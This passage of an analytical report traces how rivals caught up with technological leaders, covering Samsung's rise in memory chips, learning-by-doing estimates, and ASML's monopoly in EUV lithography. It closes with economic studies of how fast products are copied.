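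The individual entries are less certain than the trend. *Reducing the Time Gap at Samsung Semiconductor* (2009), a blog post, puts the gap at two years for the 256K chip, while *FAB / VOL. II*, an unsigned online history, puts it at about three. For the 4M chip, Kim reports success in February 1988 and a gap of six months. ETRI, the state laboratory that coordinated South Korea's 4M project, dates the success to February 1989 and puts the country a year behind Japan and the United States. Kim may be using the date of the first working chip, and ETRI the date when the production process was ready.

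Announcement dates can also be misleading. Korean officials, worried about a trade dispute with the United States, persuaded Samsung to wait a year before officially announcing its 256K chip. Measuring from the announcement would therefore overstate Samsung's lag by a year.

Toshiba had a sample 16M DRAM chip in 1989, slightly before Samsung, and Toshiba's ran much faster. But Samsung started mass production in 1991, before any other company. Asia Business Daily's *The Key Figures Behind Korea's D-RAM Success* credits Samsung with the world's first 64M chip in 1992. Samsung also became the largest seller of DRAM that year, and the largest seller of memory chips overall in 1993.

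South Korea as a country did not overtake Japan in memory chips until 1999, so Japan's lead over other countries lasted about 19 years, compared with about 12 for its companies' lead over Samsung. Japan had several large producers and an economy more than seven times the size of South Korea's in 1995.

### How Samsung closed the gap

Samsung licensed designs for 64K and 256K chips from Micron and technology for other memory chips from the Japanese firm Sharp, and put its own effort into production. South Korea had few engineers with the right experience, so Samsung opened a subsidiary in Silicon Valley in 1983 and set up a research institute at the same time. For the first few years, the subsidiary developed products and sent them to Korea for mass production. The institute improved the imported methods and gradually took over development.

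Hyundai, another of South Korea's family-controlled business groups, followed a similar plan with much less success. It opened its own Silicon Valley office and started with SRAM, a faster but more difficult kind of memory, to avoid competing with the Japanese. Design faults kept its yields too low until the end of 1985. It then bought DRAM designs from Vitelic, a small American company, but they were badly suited to mass production, and fewer than 30 percent of its 256K chips worked.

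Hyundai recovered largely by making 256K chips for Texas Instruments under contract. Its engineers learned the process while Texas Instruments paid for the work, and by 1988 Hyundai had the best yields in South Korea. Its earlier trouble with Vitelic suggests that a licensed design was of little use without the tacit knowledge of how to manufacture it. Goldstar, now LG, entered DRAM later and relied on technology from Hitachi and on engineers it recruited abroad.

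At Samsung, engineers from every stage, from design to mass production, worked together on a new chip from the beginning. Samsung had its design offices and factories on one site, which Shin says no other major chipmaker did at the time. When a fault appeared, most companies checked possible causes one at a time, starting with the most likely. Samsung would identify perhaps five possible causes and investigate them all at once, which took more people but less time. Speed mattered because prices dropped quickly. A 64K DRAM chip sold for about $3 in mid-1984 and 30 cents a year later, so a firm that started selling a year late could miss most of the revenue.

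In 1986, after Samsung had developed its 256K chip, the Korean government started a joint project to develop a 4M chip and paid about half of the nearly $100 million cost. Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar were supposed to cooperate, but Samsung would not share what it knew, so the project became a contest in which the more successful firms received more subsidised credit. Kim thinks Samsung could have made the chip without the project, though not as soon. Hyundai and Goldstar gained more, because regular meetings to judge each firm's progress let them learn how Samsung was developing the chip.

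In 1989 South Korea imported 97 percent of its chipmaking equipment and 90 percent of its raw materials. Japan, by contrast, had cut the imported share of its equipment from 70–80 percent in 1976 to about half by 1980, while toolmakers such as Nikon and Canon grew alongside its chip firms. About half of South Korea's imported tools in 1994 came from Japan, the country that Korean firms were overtaking in memory chips.

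A researcher at Hyundai's institute even thought dependence on imports was an advantage. Korean firms could choose the best machine from any American or Japanese supplier, while Japanese chipmakers tended to stay with the suppliers they already had. Chinese memory makers cannot choose as freely because they face export controls on such machines.

### Spending through the slump

Samsung entered the DRAM market in September 1984, just before prices collapsed, and had lost around $250 million by the end of 1986. In 1984 and 1985 its capital investment was about three times its chip sales. The group covered the losses with profits from telecommunications and consumer electronics and kept building factories and developing new chips, as Japanese firms had done in earlier slumps.

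The 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan, which American officials meant to restrain Japanese chipmakers, also helped Samsung become a rival to American firms. It restricted Japanese supply and pushed prices up just as demand from computer makers was recovering, and Samsung earned back five years of investment in about one year. Without the agreement, Samsung might still have survived on its group's money, but according to Kim, its finances had reached a very risky point.

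With that money Samsung outspent its competitors, investing an average of $396 million a year in DRAM from 1988 to 1991, 2.3 times as much as Toshiba, the largest Japanese investor. It also moved from 6-inch to 8-inch wafers before any other company except IBM. An 8-inch line cost 1.4 times as much as a 6-inch line and produced 1.8 times as many chips, which lowered the cost of equipment per chip by about 22 percent. Because the industry was in recession, toolmakers offered Samsung large discounts, and it paid only 1.2 times as much as for a 6-inch line, which lowered the equipment cost per chip by about a third.

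Samsung's other large decision was to fit more memory onto a chip by stacking the storage cells upwards. By the late 1980s engineers could no longer lay all the cells flat on the surface. Hitachi also stacked them, while Toshiba and NEC dug trenches into the silicon. Both methods had serious supporters, and Samsung chose stacking because it expected trenches to be harder to shrink. Toshiba and NEC ran into low yields and had to change methods partway through development, which delayed their 4M chips. It was partly luck that Samsung's two largest rivals had chosen trenches.

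Japanese leaders were also investing in specialised chips, which they expected to earn more, because they had come to see DRAM as a commodity with thin profits. Samsung had no strong position in other kinds of chip and had already spent too much on DRAM to abandon it.

### Learning by doing

Samsung's hurry to reach mass production makes sense because chips become cheaper to make with practice, an effect economists call learning by doing. In chipmaking, practice lowers costs mainly by raising the yield, the share of chips that work. As much as 90 percent of a new chip's early output may be defective, and experience can bring the failure rate below 10 percent.

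Irwin and Klenow estimated how quickly the cost of making DRAM chips fell as firms produced more of them. They used quarterly shipments by 32 firms between 1974 and 1992, covering the generations from 4K to 16M. They had no data on each firm's production costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares, using a standard model of competition in which a firm with a larger share has lower costs. On average, cost fell by about 20 percent each time accumulated output doubled. Their main estimates for individual generations ranged from 10 to 27 percent.

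At 20 percent, the disadvantage of a late start is easy to calculate:

entrant's cost / leader's cost = (1 / 0.8)^(number of doublings behind)

If each doubling of cumulative output cuts unit cost by 20 percent, an entrant that has made an eighth as many chips as the leader is three doublings behind, and its unit cost is 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.95, times the leader's. At a learning rate of 16 percent its cost would be 1.7 times the leader's, and at 28 percent it would be 2.7 times. Many policy papers of the period used 28 percent, which Irwin and Klenow traced to a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 government study that had compared industry prices with total output.

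This calculation assumes that the entrant learns only from its own production. Irwin and Klenow found that a firm also learns from other companies' production, about a third as much from each chip they make as from each chip it makes itself.

Suppose the leader has made 8 million chips, the entrant 1 million and all other firms 24 million. If each chip made by another firm counts as 0.3 of a firm's own, the entrant's experience is 1 + 0.3 × 32, or 10.6 million, and the leader's is 8 + 0.3 × 25, or 15.5 million. Learning from other firms therefore cuts the late entrant's gap in experience from three doublings to about half a doubling, and its cost is only about 13 percent higher than the leader's.

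The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much isolation raised Soviet chip costs. If Soviet microprocessor output was 100 to 1,000 times lower than the West's, as the CIA suspected, the learning rate for DRAM applied, and Soviet engineers learned nothing from abroad, a Soviet chip would have cost four to nine times as much to make as one from a single firm that produced the West's entire output. Soviet engineers did learn from abroad, and no Western firm produced all of that output, so the true disadvantage was probably smaller.

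In the 1980s some American scholars, including Borrus and his co-authors, argued that Japanese policy kept these benefits inside Japan. Irwin and Klenow found no sign of this. Firms learned about as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones, and Japanese firms learned no faster than others. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied EPROMs, a type of chip that keeps its data without power, and likewise found little difference between learning from foreign firms and learning from domestic ones. But Gruber saw some signs that Japanese companies learned faster.

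Neither result shows how the knowledge spread. Engineers may have passed it on when they changed jobs or talked to one another, and firms may have shared it in joint ventures. Irwin and Klenow tested whether joint venture partners learned more from each other than from other firms, but their data were too imprecise to tell. An export control might block some of these routes and leave others open, so their figure of one third cannot be applied directly to a country under an embargo.

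Researchers also disagree about whether experience with one generation of chips helps with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a weak effect in two of seven DRAM generations and none in the rest. If they are right, past experience gives established firms little advantage in a new generation, which would help explain how Japanese firms and then Samsung overtook the leaders so quickly. Gruber found that learning carried over from one generation of EPROM to the next, which would favour whoever was already ahead.

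*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that yields rise because engineers deliberately work on them, not just because a factory makes more chips. It also found that some of what engineers learn while developing a process is lost when they move it to another factory. Samsung kept its designers and production lines on one site, which would have avoided part of that loss.

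### What Japan and South Korea had that others lacked

Japan and South Korea were American allies, and their companies could buy American designs, sell in the American market and order almost any chipmaking tool. The Soviet Union faced export controls on all of this. In 1988 about 70 percent of South Korea's chip exports were made under contract for other companies, including American firms such as IBM, Texas Instruments and Intel.

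That comparison cannot separate the effect of access from the effect of the economic system, because Samsung also had commercial customers and strong reasons to please them. Still, Samsung probably could not have passed the leaders in nine years without foreign equipment. It imported nearly all its tools and made no serious attempt to develop its own in that time.

Both cases are also successes. Shin notes that theories of how latecomers catch up tend to be based on countries that succeeded, and are less useful for explaining those that failed. Even in South Korea, Samsung needed nine years after its first DRAM to take the lead, and Hyundai needed five just to turn a profit.

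The lead in memory chips changed hands twice in about twelve years and then stayed with Samsung, which had held it for more than two decades when Shin was writing in 2015. Samsung had learned from Japan's experience to move to larger wafers before its rivals. It began testing 12-inch wafers in 1997, two to four years before its competitors, and started mass production on them in 2001. SK Hynix, the successor to Hyundai's and LG's chip businesses, took second place in DRAM after hiring a senior Samsung engineer who brought Samsung's production methods with him. By then, newcomers had to match two Korean firms that kept investing during slumps, and none did.

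### Why Japan's lead did not spread

In the late 1980s many Americans expected Japan's success in chips to help its economy overtake that of the United States. A 1990 Commerce Department report projected that the United States would trail Japan in most of twelve emerging technologies before 2000. Japan also made more computers than the United States in 1990. But Japan's growth stalled in the 1990s, while American productivity accelerated.

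Ding explains this by separating the ability to make a technology from the ability to use it. Computers are a general-purpose technology, so they raise productivity only after banks, shops, factories and offices have reorganised their work around them. That takes decades, and Japan did it more slowly than America. Japanese industries that made computers and chips improved their productivity about as fast as America's, but those that used them fell far behind.

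The difference was especially clear in services that relied on computers. Between the first and second halves of the 1990s, these services' contribution to annual labour productivity growth in the United States rose from just over 0.2 percentage points to more than 1.2. In Japan it fell from just over 0.6 points to less than 0.2. Ding attributes much of this to Japan's shortage of software engineers. In 1995 the United States added 68 percent more computing workers than Japan did, and by 2001 it was adding nearly three times as many. Japan eventually caught up in using computers, but at least five years late.

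Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, puts more weight on how Japan organised innovation. About two-thirds of Japanese research and development went into improving processes, and groups of closely linked companies were good at coordinating gradual improvements. This approach worked well for making a known product such as DRAM cheaper and more reliable, but badly once the most valuable innovations moved to software, where nobody knew in advance which products would succeed.

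Frey argues that American antitrust policy kept the computer industry open to new firms by forcing IBM to sell its software separately and by breaking up AT&T. Shin sees the same policy as one reason American firms lost in memory chips, because it kept both companies out of the open chip market. Both could be right, since large, patient investors had an advantage in memory, while software benefited from many small experiments.

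The productivity figures favour Ding's explanation. If Japan's main weakness had been in invention, its computer and chip industries should have suffered at least as much as the industries that bought their products, but they kept pace with America's. Ding treats this evidence cautiously because a change in economic leadership that never happened is a weaker test of a theory than one that did.

Frey's account is better at explaining the later decline of Japan's chip companies. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, six of the world's ten largest chip firms were Japanese in 1989, but only two were in 2006. By then, the United States had four and South Korea had two.

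## Chipmaking lithography and ASML's monopoly, 1978 to 2026

In 1978 the American company GCA announced a stepper, a lithography machine that prints a wafer one small area at a time. The lead in lithography has changed hands twice since then, as it did in memory chips. Nikon and Canon of Japan took it from American firms in the 1980s, and ASML overtook them around 2002. ASML has kept the lead since, and it has no competitor in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography.

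GCA's head start was tiny. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *g-line stepper*, Nikon delivered a stepper to Japan's VLSI research association the same year and began selling a commercial model in 1980. Philips, the Dutch electronics company, had invented one independently. The early leaders in lithography therefore led only in sales, since their rivals could also make the product, whereas ASML has a technological monopoly in EUV.

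### From GCA to Nikon and Canon

GCA had about 90 percent of the world stepper market in 1980, according to Chuma and Aoshima's *Determinants of Microlithography Industry Leadership*. It had a smaller share of the lithography market as a whole, which another American firm, Perkin-Elmer, led with an older type of machine. The table's shares for 1982 and 1989 cover all lithography equipment and come from Pieczulewski's *Benchmarking Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Development & Sourcing Practices Among Leading-Edge U.S. Manufacturers* (1995). The later shares cover steppers and their successors and come from Chuma and Aoshima.

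| Maker | 1982 | 1989 | 1995 | 2000 | Early 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perkin-Elmer, later SVG (US) | 32.6% | 5.8% | | 7% | bought by ASML |
| GCA (US) | 10.4% | 9.3% | | | |
| Nikon (Japan) | 13.5% | 37.9% | 45% | 36% | 31% |
| Canon (Japan) | 15.8% | 24.1% | 29% | 21% | 20% |
| ASML (Netherlands) | | 8.8% | 14% | 30% | 45% |

GCA lost its Japanese customers largely through poor service. A former executive recalled that by 1980 these customers found its stepper slow, hard to operate and often out of order. They began to set their own performance requirements, but GCA assumed that a machine good enough for American chipmakers should be good enough for them.

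Nikon already had much of the skill needed to build a stepper. It had ground microscope lenses since 1925 and built precise controls for telescopes. Yoshida, who worked on Nikon's stepper, says in SEMI's *Oral History Interview Shoichiro Yoshida* that the first order came from the government-led VLSI association. Nikon was not a member and did not share in the research results, but it learned exactly what five large chipmakers wanted and had a guaranteed buyer for its prototype. Pieczulewski thinks the specifications mattered far more than the money. The payment Canon received for a different prototype covered only a fifth to a quarter of what Canon spent on development.

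Those chipmakers then grew very quickly. Nikon matched GCA in the world stepper market in 1985, while Japanese firms were taking over the market for 256K memory chips. American firms lost the lead in lithography equipment mostly because they missed the market's growth. Between 1982 and 1989, world sales nearly tripled, but American firms' sales slipped from $240 million to $215 million.

### How ASML overtook them

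Philips and the equipment maker ASM International set up ASML in 1984, in what ASML's *History* describes as a leaky shed. Its first machine, which moved the wafer with oil pressure, leaked and sold badly. According to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026), by 1988 ASM International had pulled out and Philips was considering closing ASML. Gerd Lorenz, a Philips board member, saved ASML by arguing that Europe was becoming too dependent on Asia for strategic technology.

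ASML's first success was the PAS 5500 of 1991. Nikon's equivalent was more precise, but ASML built its machine from separate modules that engineers could quickly replace at the customer's factory. That helped persuade IBM to buy it.

Chuma and Aoshima, who interviewed engineers at ASML, Nikon and Canon in 2000 and 2001, doubt that modular design was the main reason for ASML's rise. Nikon and Canon soon delivered their machines about as quickly, and even ASML's machines needed 20 to 30 days of adjustment at its factory and as long again at the customer's. Chuma and Aoshima give more weight to what ASML learned from other companies. At IMEC, a Belgian research institute, it worked alongside chipmakers and the suppliers of masks and light-sensitive coatings. Nikon and Canon had no such meeting place, and until the late 1990s Japanese chipmakers told them little about their chipmaking processes.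 ASML could therefore write software that suited its customers better. A design director at a Japanese company admitted that "we are likely to be defeated in software".

ASML also chose the right technology. Around 2000 the industry expected to move from light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres to 157, and Chuma and Aoshima suggested that Nikon's habit of adjusting lenses by hand might suit the new machines. But ordinary glass absorbed and distorted the shorter wavelength, and the crystal lenses Nikon needed were expensive and prone to cracking. Burn Lin, a researcher at TSMC, advised ASML to keep the 193-nanometre light and sharpen the image by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion lithography. ASML also introduced a machine that measured one wafer while printing another. By the time Nikon abandoned the 157-nanometre project in 2005, ASML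 had 53 percent of the market.

The date when ASML took the lead depends on how market share is measured. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Can Nikon or Canon Ever Catch ASML in the Lithography Market?*, ASML was still third in 2001, with 22.4 percent of machines shipped, and had reached 57 percent by 2011. Chuma and Aoshima's higher figures for ASML probably measure revenue, since ASML's machines later sold for nearly twice as much as comparable Nikon machines.

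### How an EUV machine prints

Engineers estimate the smallest feature a lithography machine can print with the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML's *Strategic report* uses to explain the company's progress:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide an angle of light the lenses or mirrors can gather, and k₁ depends on the rest of the process. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of the wavelength used in the most advanced DUV machines, although those machines partly compensate with a larger NA. With k₁ at 0.5, an EUV machine with an NA of 0.25 can print 27-nanometre features. At the same k₁, ASML's standard machines, which now have an NA of 0.33, would print features of about 20 nanometres, and its newest, with an NA of 0.55, would print features of about 12.

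No lamp or laser produces this light directly, so the machine makes it from tin:

1. A generator releases droplets of molten tin, each about 30 micrometres wide, into a vacuum.
2. A laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a second, stronger pulse vaporises it into a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. The plasma gives off EUV light. This happens 50,000 to 60,000 times a second.
3. A curved mirror collects the light and sends it on to other mirrors. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the whole path has to be in a vacuum and the machine cannot use lenses.
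4. The light bounces off the mask, and more mirrors shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size on the wafer.

The mirrors in EUV machines have more than 100 layers. If one were enlarged to the size of Germany, its bumps would be millimetres high. ASML estimates that EUV cuts the lithography steps for a 7-nanometre chip from 34 to 9 by avoiding multipatterning.

### From consortium to factory

In 1984 Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, started the work that led to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. When he presented his first images two years later, his audience hardly believed them. American national laboratories took up the idea, but in the mid-1990s the Department of Energy stopped paying for the research. Intel organised a consortium of companies, EUV LLC, to keep it going (VerWey 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*).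 In 1997 the consortium promised the laboratories $250 million, and the same year an industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidates to replace existing lithography.

The consortium at first included only one established lithography maker, Silicon Valley Group (SVG), which had taken over Perkin-Elmer's business and had about 5 percent of the market. The other members did not want to depend on such a small supplier. The American government would not accept Nikon or Canon because it feared Japanese competition, but in 1999 it let ASML join. ASML promised to buy 55 percent of the parts for its EUV machines from American suppliers, a commitment that Works in Progress says nobody enforced. In 2001 ASML bought SVG, leaving the United States without a lithography maker of its own.

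| Year | Stage of EUV |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Intel and partners form EUV LLC; ASML starts its own programme |
| 1999 | ASML joins EUV LLC |
| 2006 | ASML ships two demonstration tools to research centres |
| 2010 | First full prototype goes to Samsung |
| 2013 | First machine that ASML calls a production system |
| 2017 | First machine suited to high-volume production |
| 2019 | Samsung and TSMC sell 7-nanometre chips made with EUV |
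| 2020 | TSMC makes 5-nanometre chips with EUV |

EUV took 22 years to get from the consortium to commercial use, and its developers repeatedly underestimated how long it would take. The consortium had wanted a machine in a factory by 2004. In 2005, an outsider told an industry conference that "no one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." Stoeldraijer, Ockwell and Wagner (2009) presented an ASML roadmap with a machine that would print 125 wafers an hour by about 2012, but ASML didn't reach that speed until 2018. According to Hofman's *Making EUV* (2022), Jos Benschop, who started the company's EUV programme, had predicted volume production in 2006. At a conference in 2019, Hofman writes, he waved a phone containing an EUV-made chip and apologised for being 13 years late.

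### The part that took longest

The light source took longest to develop. Engineers had expected the mirrors to be the hardest part, but the German optics firm Zeiss solved that problem early. ASML tried xenon before settling on tin, and Low and colleagues count xenon among the dead ends that a later builder can skip. The source in the 2010 prototype produced one watt of EUV light, enough for experiments but far too little for a factory. ASML's *Our business strategy* gives 250 watts for 2018, which allowed 125 wafers an hour. Power therefore doubled about once a year on average.

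More power also produced more debris. Exploding tin coats the collecting mirror and dulls it, so engineers from ASML and TSMC redesigned the source to use droplets about half the size. Their target was 500 wafers a day for a month. At the speed the machines reached in 2018, 500 wafers would take four hours, which suggests that the early machines' main weakness was that they broke down.

Chipmakers also needed defect-free masks, suitable coatings and new design software. Benschop thinks chipmakers took one or two process nodes after EUV's launch to learn to use it.

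The 22 years were partly the result of low effort. DUV with immersion and multipatterning kept improving, which made EUV less urgent in the early 2000s. In 2001 ASML gave its prototype "a small group of people and modest resources". Its research spending did not pass $1 billion a year until 2015, when it was more than double the 2010 figure. The American hydrogen bomb programme also spent more than four of its seven years at low priority, so neither programme's length shows how quickly a determined effort could have succeeded.

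### Why Nikon and Canon gave up

Canon and Nikon first pursued other technologies. Canon invested in a form of X-ray lithography and announced in 2000 that it would stop. Nikon worked on printing with electron beams until 2005, when it concluded the method would never be fast enough. World chip sales also fell 32 percent after the dot-com crash of 2001, which cut research budgets throughout the industry.

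Exclusion from EUV LLC set the Japanese firms back further. The consortium's former head later wrote that the exclusion had "prevented the development of a robust competitive environment" for EUV. But they had their own state-funded EUV programme, which exchanged technical information with the Americans from 2001. Intel also wanted a second supplier and bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds in 2003, partly to keep Nikon committed to EUV.

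Nikon also built EUV machines. In 2007, a year after ASML shipped its demonstration tools, Nikon reported that its first two machines would go to Intel and a Japanese joint venture. If both worked as intended, it took a rival about one year to copy an EUV demonstration tool. Nikon never matched ASML, however, because it never developed its machine into one that a factory could use profitably.

Canon left the race in 2009. VerWey dates Nikon's exit to 2011, but its withdrawal seems to have been gradual. At its symposium that year, Nikon presented results from its EUV tool but recommended immersion for features down to about 20 nanometres. By 2012, according to Nikon's *The Future of 450 mm and EUV Highlighted at LithoVision*, the company considered immersion its primary solution. Nikon admitted in its 2013 annual report that EUV had not gone as planned, and did not mention it in later reports.

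The decision made commercial sense. In 2001 lithography makers had quoted $15 million to $20 million for an EUV machine, but by 2010 the cost was $120 million. By one estimate the industry had invested more than $20 billion in EUV by 2014, with no guarantee of a return. ASML could afford the risk better than Nikon because it had two-thirds of the lithography market by 2010, but it also ran short of money. In 2012 it sold 23 percent of itself to its three largest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, which together committed $6 billion, so a rival would then have had to sell to companies that owned part of ASML.

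### Why no newcomer has replaced them

ASML buys about 80 percent of its materials from its 5,100 suppliers, and the most important suppliers are closed to competitors. Zeiss also once sold lenses to GCA and Hitachi, but both left the market. Zeiss's chip-optics subsidiary now makes EUV mirrors only for ASML, which owns 24.9 percent of the subsidiary. Around 2000, the American company Cymer made most of the lasers in all three lithography firms' machines. ASML bought Cymer in 2013 for $2.5 billion, largely to finish the EUV light source. Low and colleagues report that ASML's contracts also bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else.

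These arrangements probably do more to keep newcomers out than they did to help ASML beat Nikon and Canon, which made their own lenses. Most of them were also made after ASML had pulled ahead.

A newcomer would also lack the tacit knowledge that comes from running the machines. In the DUV era, a Canon engineer told Chuma and Aoshima that about 90 percent of the know-how for solving problems came from rules of thumb drawn from test data, and only 10 percent from theory. An ASML engineer once told the founder of a Chinese lithography company that the company could not copy ASML's machines even with the blueprints. Such confidence from a leader is weak evidence, since General Groves wrote much the same about the Soviet bomb in 1948, a year before the Soviet test. But the Soviet project needed a handful of bombs, while a chip factory needs a machine that prints thousands of wafers a day without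 stopping.

### What seven years without a rival prove

ASML's monopoly on commercial EUV has lasted seven years since the first chips made with it went on sale in 2019, about as long as Britain took to test an atomic bomb after the United States did. But for most of the time since 2019, almost everyone who wanted an EUV machine could order one from ASML, so a firm that built a worse copy would have struggled to sell it to chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

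Market share is a poor guide to what competitors can make, as immersion lithography shows. Low and colleagues cite figures for 2024 that give ASML 98.7 percent of that market and Nikon 1.3 percent. This scores about 9,740 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, nearly as high as EUV's 10,000. Yet Nikon can build immersion machines, and customers prefer ASML's. A country that lost access to ASML's immersion machines could therefore turn to Nikon. If it lost access to ASML's EUV machines, it would have to start from a much earlier stage, because Nikon stopped before it had a commercial EUV product.

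ASML kept 52.8 percent of its €32.7 billion in sales in 2025 after production costs, and Intel's purchase of Nikon's bonds suggests that chipmakers would welcome a second supplier. None has emerged despite these incentives, which shows that investors thought competing would cost too much for the likely return. A newcomer would have to spend billions over many years to enter a market that was buying about 40 machines a year in 2022. Start-ups such as Substrate, an American company working on X-ray lithography, have only recently tried.

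For a government that cannot buy from ASML, even a poor machine is better than none, and it can keep funding a project that would bankrupt a company. China is the main country in this position, and has been only since 2019, when the Netherlands blocked the sale of an EUV machine under American pressure. The seven years from 2019 to 2026 therefore measure how long commercial firms chose to stay out, and are weak evidence of how fast a state cut off from ASML could copy the machine.

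The failed attempts are better evidence that EUV is hard. Nikon and Canon were the world's leading lithography firms in the 1990s and had a strong incentive to succeed, yet neither produced a commercial EUV machine. ASML took 13 years to get from demonstration tools to commercial chips, with Zeiss's mirrors, its customers' money and TSMC's engineers. A state could outspend ASML's early programme and learn from its mistakes, but it would have to find substitutes for those partners.

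Rivals also have to match machines that keep improving. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research in 2025, and its latest standard EUV machine prints 220 wafers an hour, compared with 125 in 2018. It expects chipmakers to start mass production with its 0.55 NA machines in 2027, two years later than it predicted in 2022.

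## Studies of how fast rivals copy in larger samples

The atomic bomb, the memory chip and the EUV machine were all hard to make, and they are famous because a great deal depended on them. Most technological leads involve more ordinary products. Economists have timed how quickly rivals copied dozens of commercial products, and one economist used Napoleon's blockade of Britain to compare regions that lost easy access to a foreign product with regions that mostly kept it. Their results give a base rate to compare with the famous cases, although few of the copiers they studied were cut off from the original.

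### The cost and time of copying

In 1981 the economist Edwin Mansfield, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, published the first study to measure how much imitators save. They collected data on 48 new products, chosen more or less at random, from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Mansfield explains in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that they counted all the costs of bringing a product to market, from applied research to the factory and marketing. They measured time from the start of a firm's applied research to when its product went on sale.

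On average, imitating a product cost 65 percent as much as inventing it and took 70 percent as long. This gives a simple formula for the first-copy time, counted from the day the inventor's product goes on sale:

first-copy time = delay before the rival starts + (0.7 × the inventor's development time)

If the inventor took five years to develop a product and a rival starts work on launch day, the copy arrives three and a half years later. If the rival waits four years to start, the copy arrives seven and a half years after launch, so the delay can matter more than the time saved by copying.

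Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, copying took either less than 40 percent as long as inventing or longer than inventing. For about one in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing. This was usually because the inventor had better know-how from long experience with similar products, and patents do not disclose such know-how.

Patents made less difference than people often assume. Rivals copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. The firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by about 30 percent for prescription drugs and about 7 percent in electronics and machinery. A government that ignored foreign patents would therefore make drugs much cheaper to copy, but electronics only slightly cheaper.

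The imitators in this study copied legally, in peacetime, within an open economy. A state under an embargo has fewer sources of help, so 70 percent is probably too low an estimate for one. The Soviet atomic bomb took about half a year longer than the Manhattan Project, even though the Soviets had a stolen design.

### How rivals learn what they need

Mansfield later used data from 100 American firms to study how fast information leaks. Rivals generally learned of a decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months. Detailed information about how a new product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

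Using such information takes longer. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how knowledge spreads through the American economy. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology.

Some of the most useful knowledge passes between engineers who help each other. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at 11 American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap. Ten of the firms routinely traded know-how they considered proprietary, sometimes with direct competitors. Some trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. The eleventh firm did not routinely trade know-how, and was included because others had described it as an exception.

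The managers traded only with firms that could offer something in return. Equipment suppliers also carried news of improvements from plant to plant. A country under an embargo loses many of these contacts, and one that is far behind has little to trade. But trading varies by industry, and von Hippel found little or none among makers of powdered metals.

Multinational companies also move technology between countries. According to Mansfield, about 75 percent of the technologies that American firms passed to their subsidiaries in developed countries between 1969 and 1978 were less than five years old, compared with about 27 percent in the 1960s.

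Companies were more careful with production methods than with products. Seven large chemical companies surveyed in Mansfield's *R&D and Innovation* (1984) expected to use foreign subsidiaries as the main channel for 72 percent of their projects on entirely new products, but for only 17 percent of those on entirely new processes. The firms thought it harder to tell whether a foreign competitor was illegally copying a process than a product. Much of the skill in chipmaking lies in the process, so that knowledge would probably spread slowly even without an embargo.

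### Faster entry over the twentieth century

The best-known evidence that monopolies have become shorter is Agarwal and Gort's *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887–1986* (2001). They measured the time between commercial launch and the entry of later competitors for 46 major product innovations in the United States. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986.

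That is a fall of about 90 percent, or a halving about every 23 years. Extending the trend to a particular technology today would be a mistake. Another 50 years at that rate would bring the average down to about nine months, yet ASML has had no commercial rival in EUV lithography for seven years.

Entry depends on whether firms want to compete as well as whether they can make the product. A competitor that stayed out for 30 years might have been unable to copy the product, short of money, or unconvinced that it would sell. Falling entry times are therefore good evidence that monopolies in ordinary goods no longer last as long, but weaker evidence that the goods have become easier to make.

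Rivals can also take a long time to match a pioneer after entering its market. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* examined 34 categories of frequently purchased consumer goods and found that the second brand to enter needed more than two decades to eliminate the pioneer's market-share advantage. Shoppers' habits presumably explain part of that delay, and they would matter less where a government can order its own factories and armed forces to buy the domestic version.

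### Weapons that are harder to copy

Scholars of international relations have often assumed that lagging countries can catch up cheaply by using what the leaders have already discovered, which they call the "advantage of backwardness". Mansfield's 65 and 70 percent in effect measure this advantage for commercial products. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that it has disappeared for advanced weapons because imitation no longer saves time or money.

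The brothers Andrea and Mauro Gilli compare two attempts to match a leading power's weapons. Before the First World War, Germany built a big-gun battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* and challenged British naval superiority. A century later, China was struggling to match American stealth fighters. The brothers attribute the difference to the complexity of modern weapons. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, they argued that this complexity has also made industrial espionage and reverse engineering much less useful.

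Small errors in a modern aircraft can have large effects. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the brothers note that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. They judged that China lagged in engines, aerospace software and stealth, and that similar problems had troubled the J-15, an older Chinese fighter. In War on the Rocks, a defence website, they added that better radar had left stealth aircraft designers even less room for error.

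Suppose a machine works only if every part works, and each part has a 0.1 percent chance of failing. A machine with 100 parts then works about 90 percent of the time, one with 1,000 parts 37 percent of the time, and one with 10,000 parts almost never. For the largest machine to work half the time, the chance of failure per part has to fall to about 0.007 percent. Real machines have backups and their parts do not fail independently, but a copier still has to make each part far more reliably as the number of parts grows. The copier can learn the shape of a part from a stolen drawing but may not learn from it how to make 10,000 parts without a flaw.

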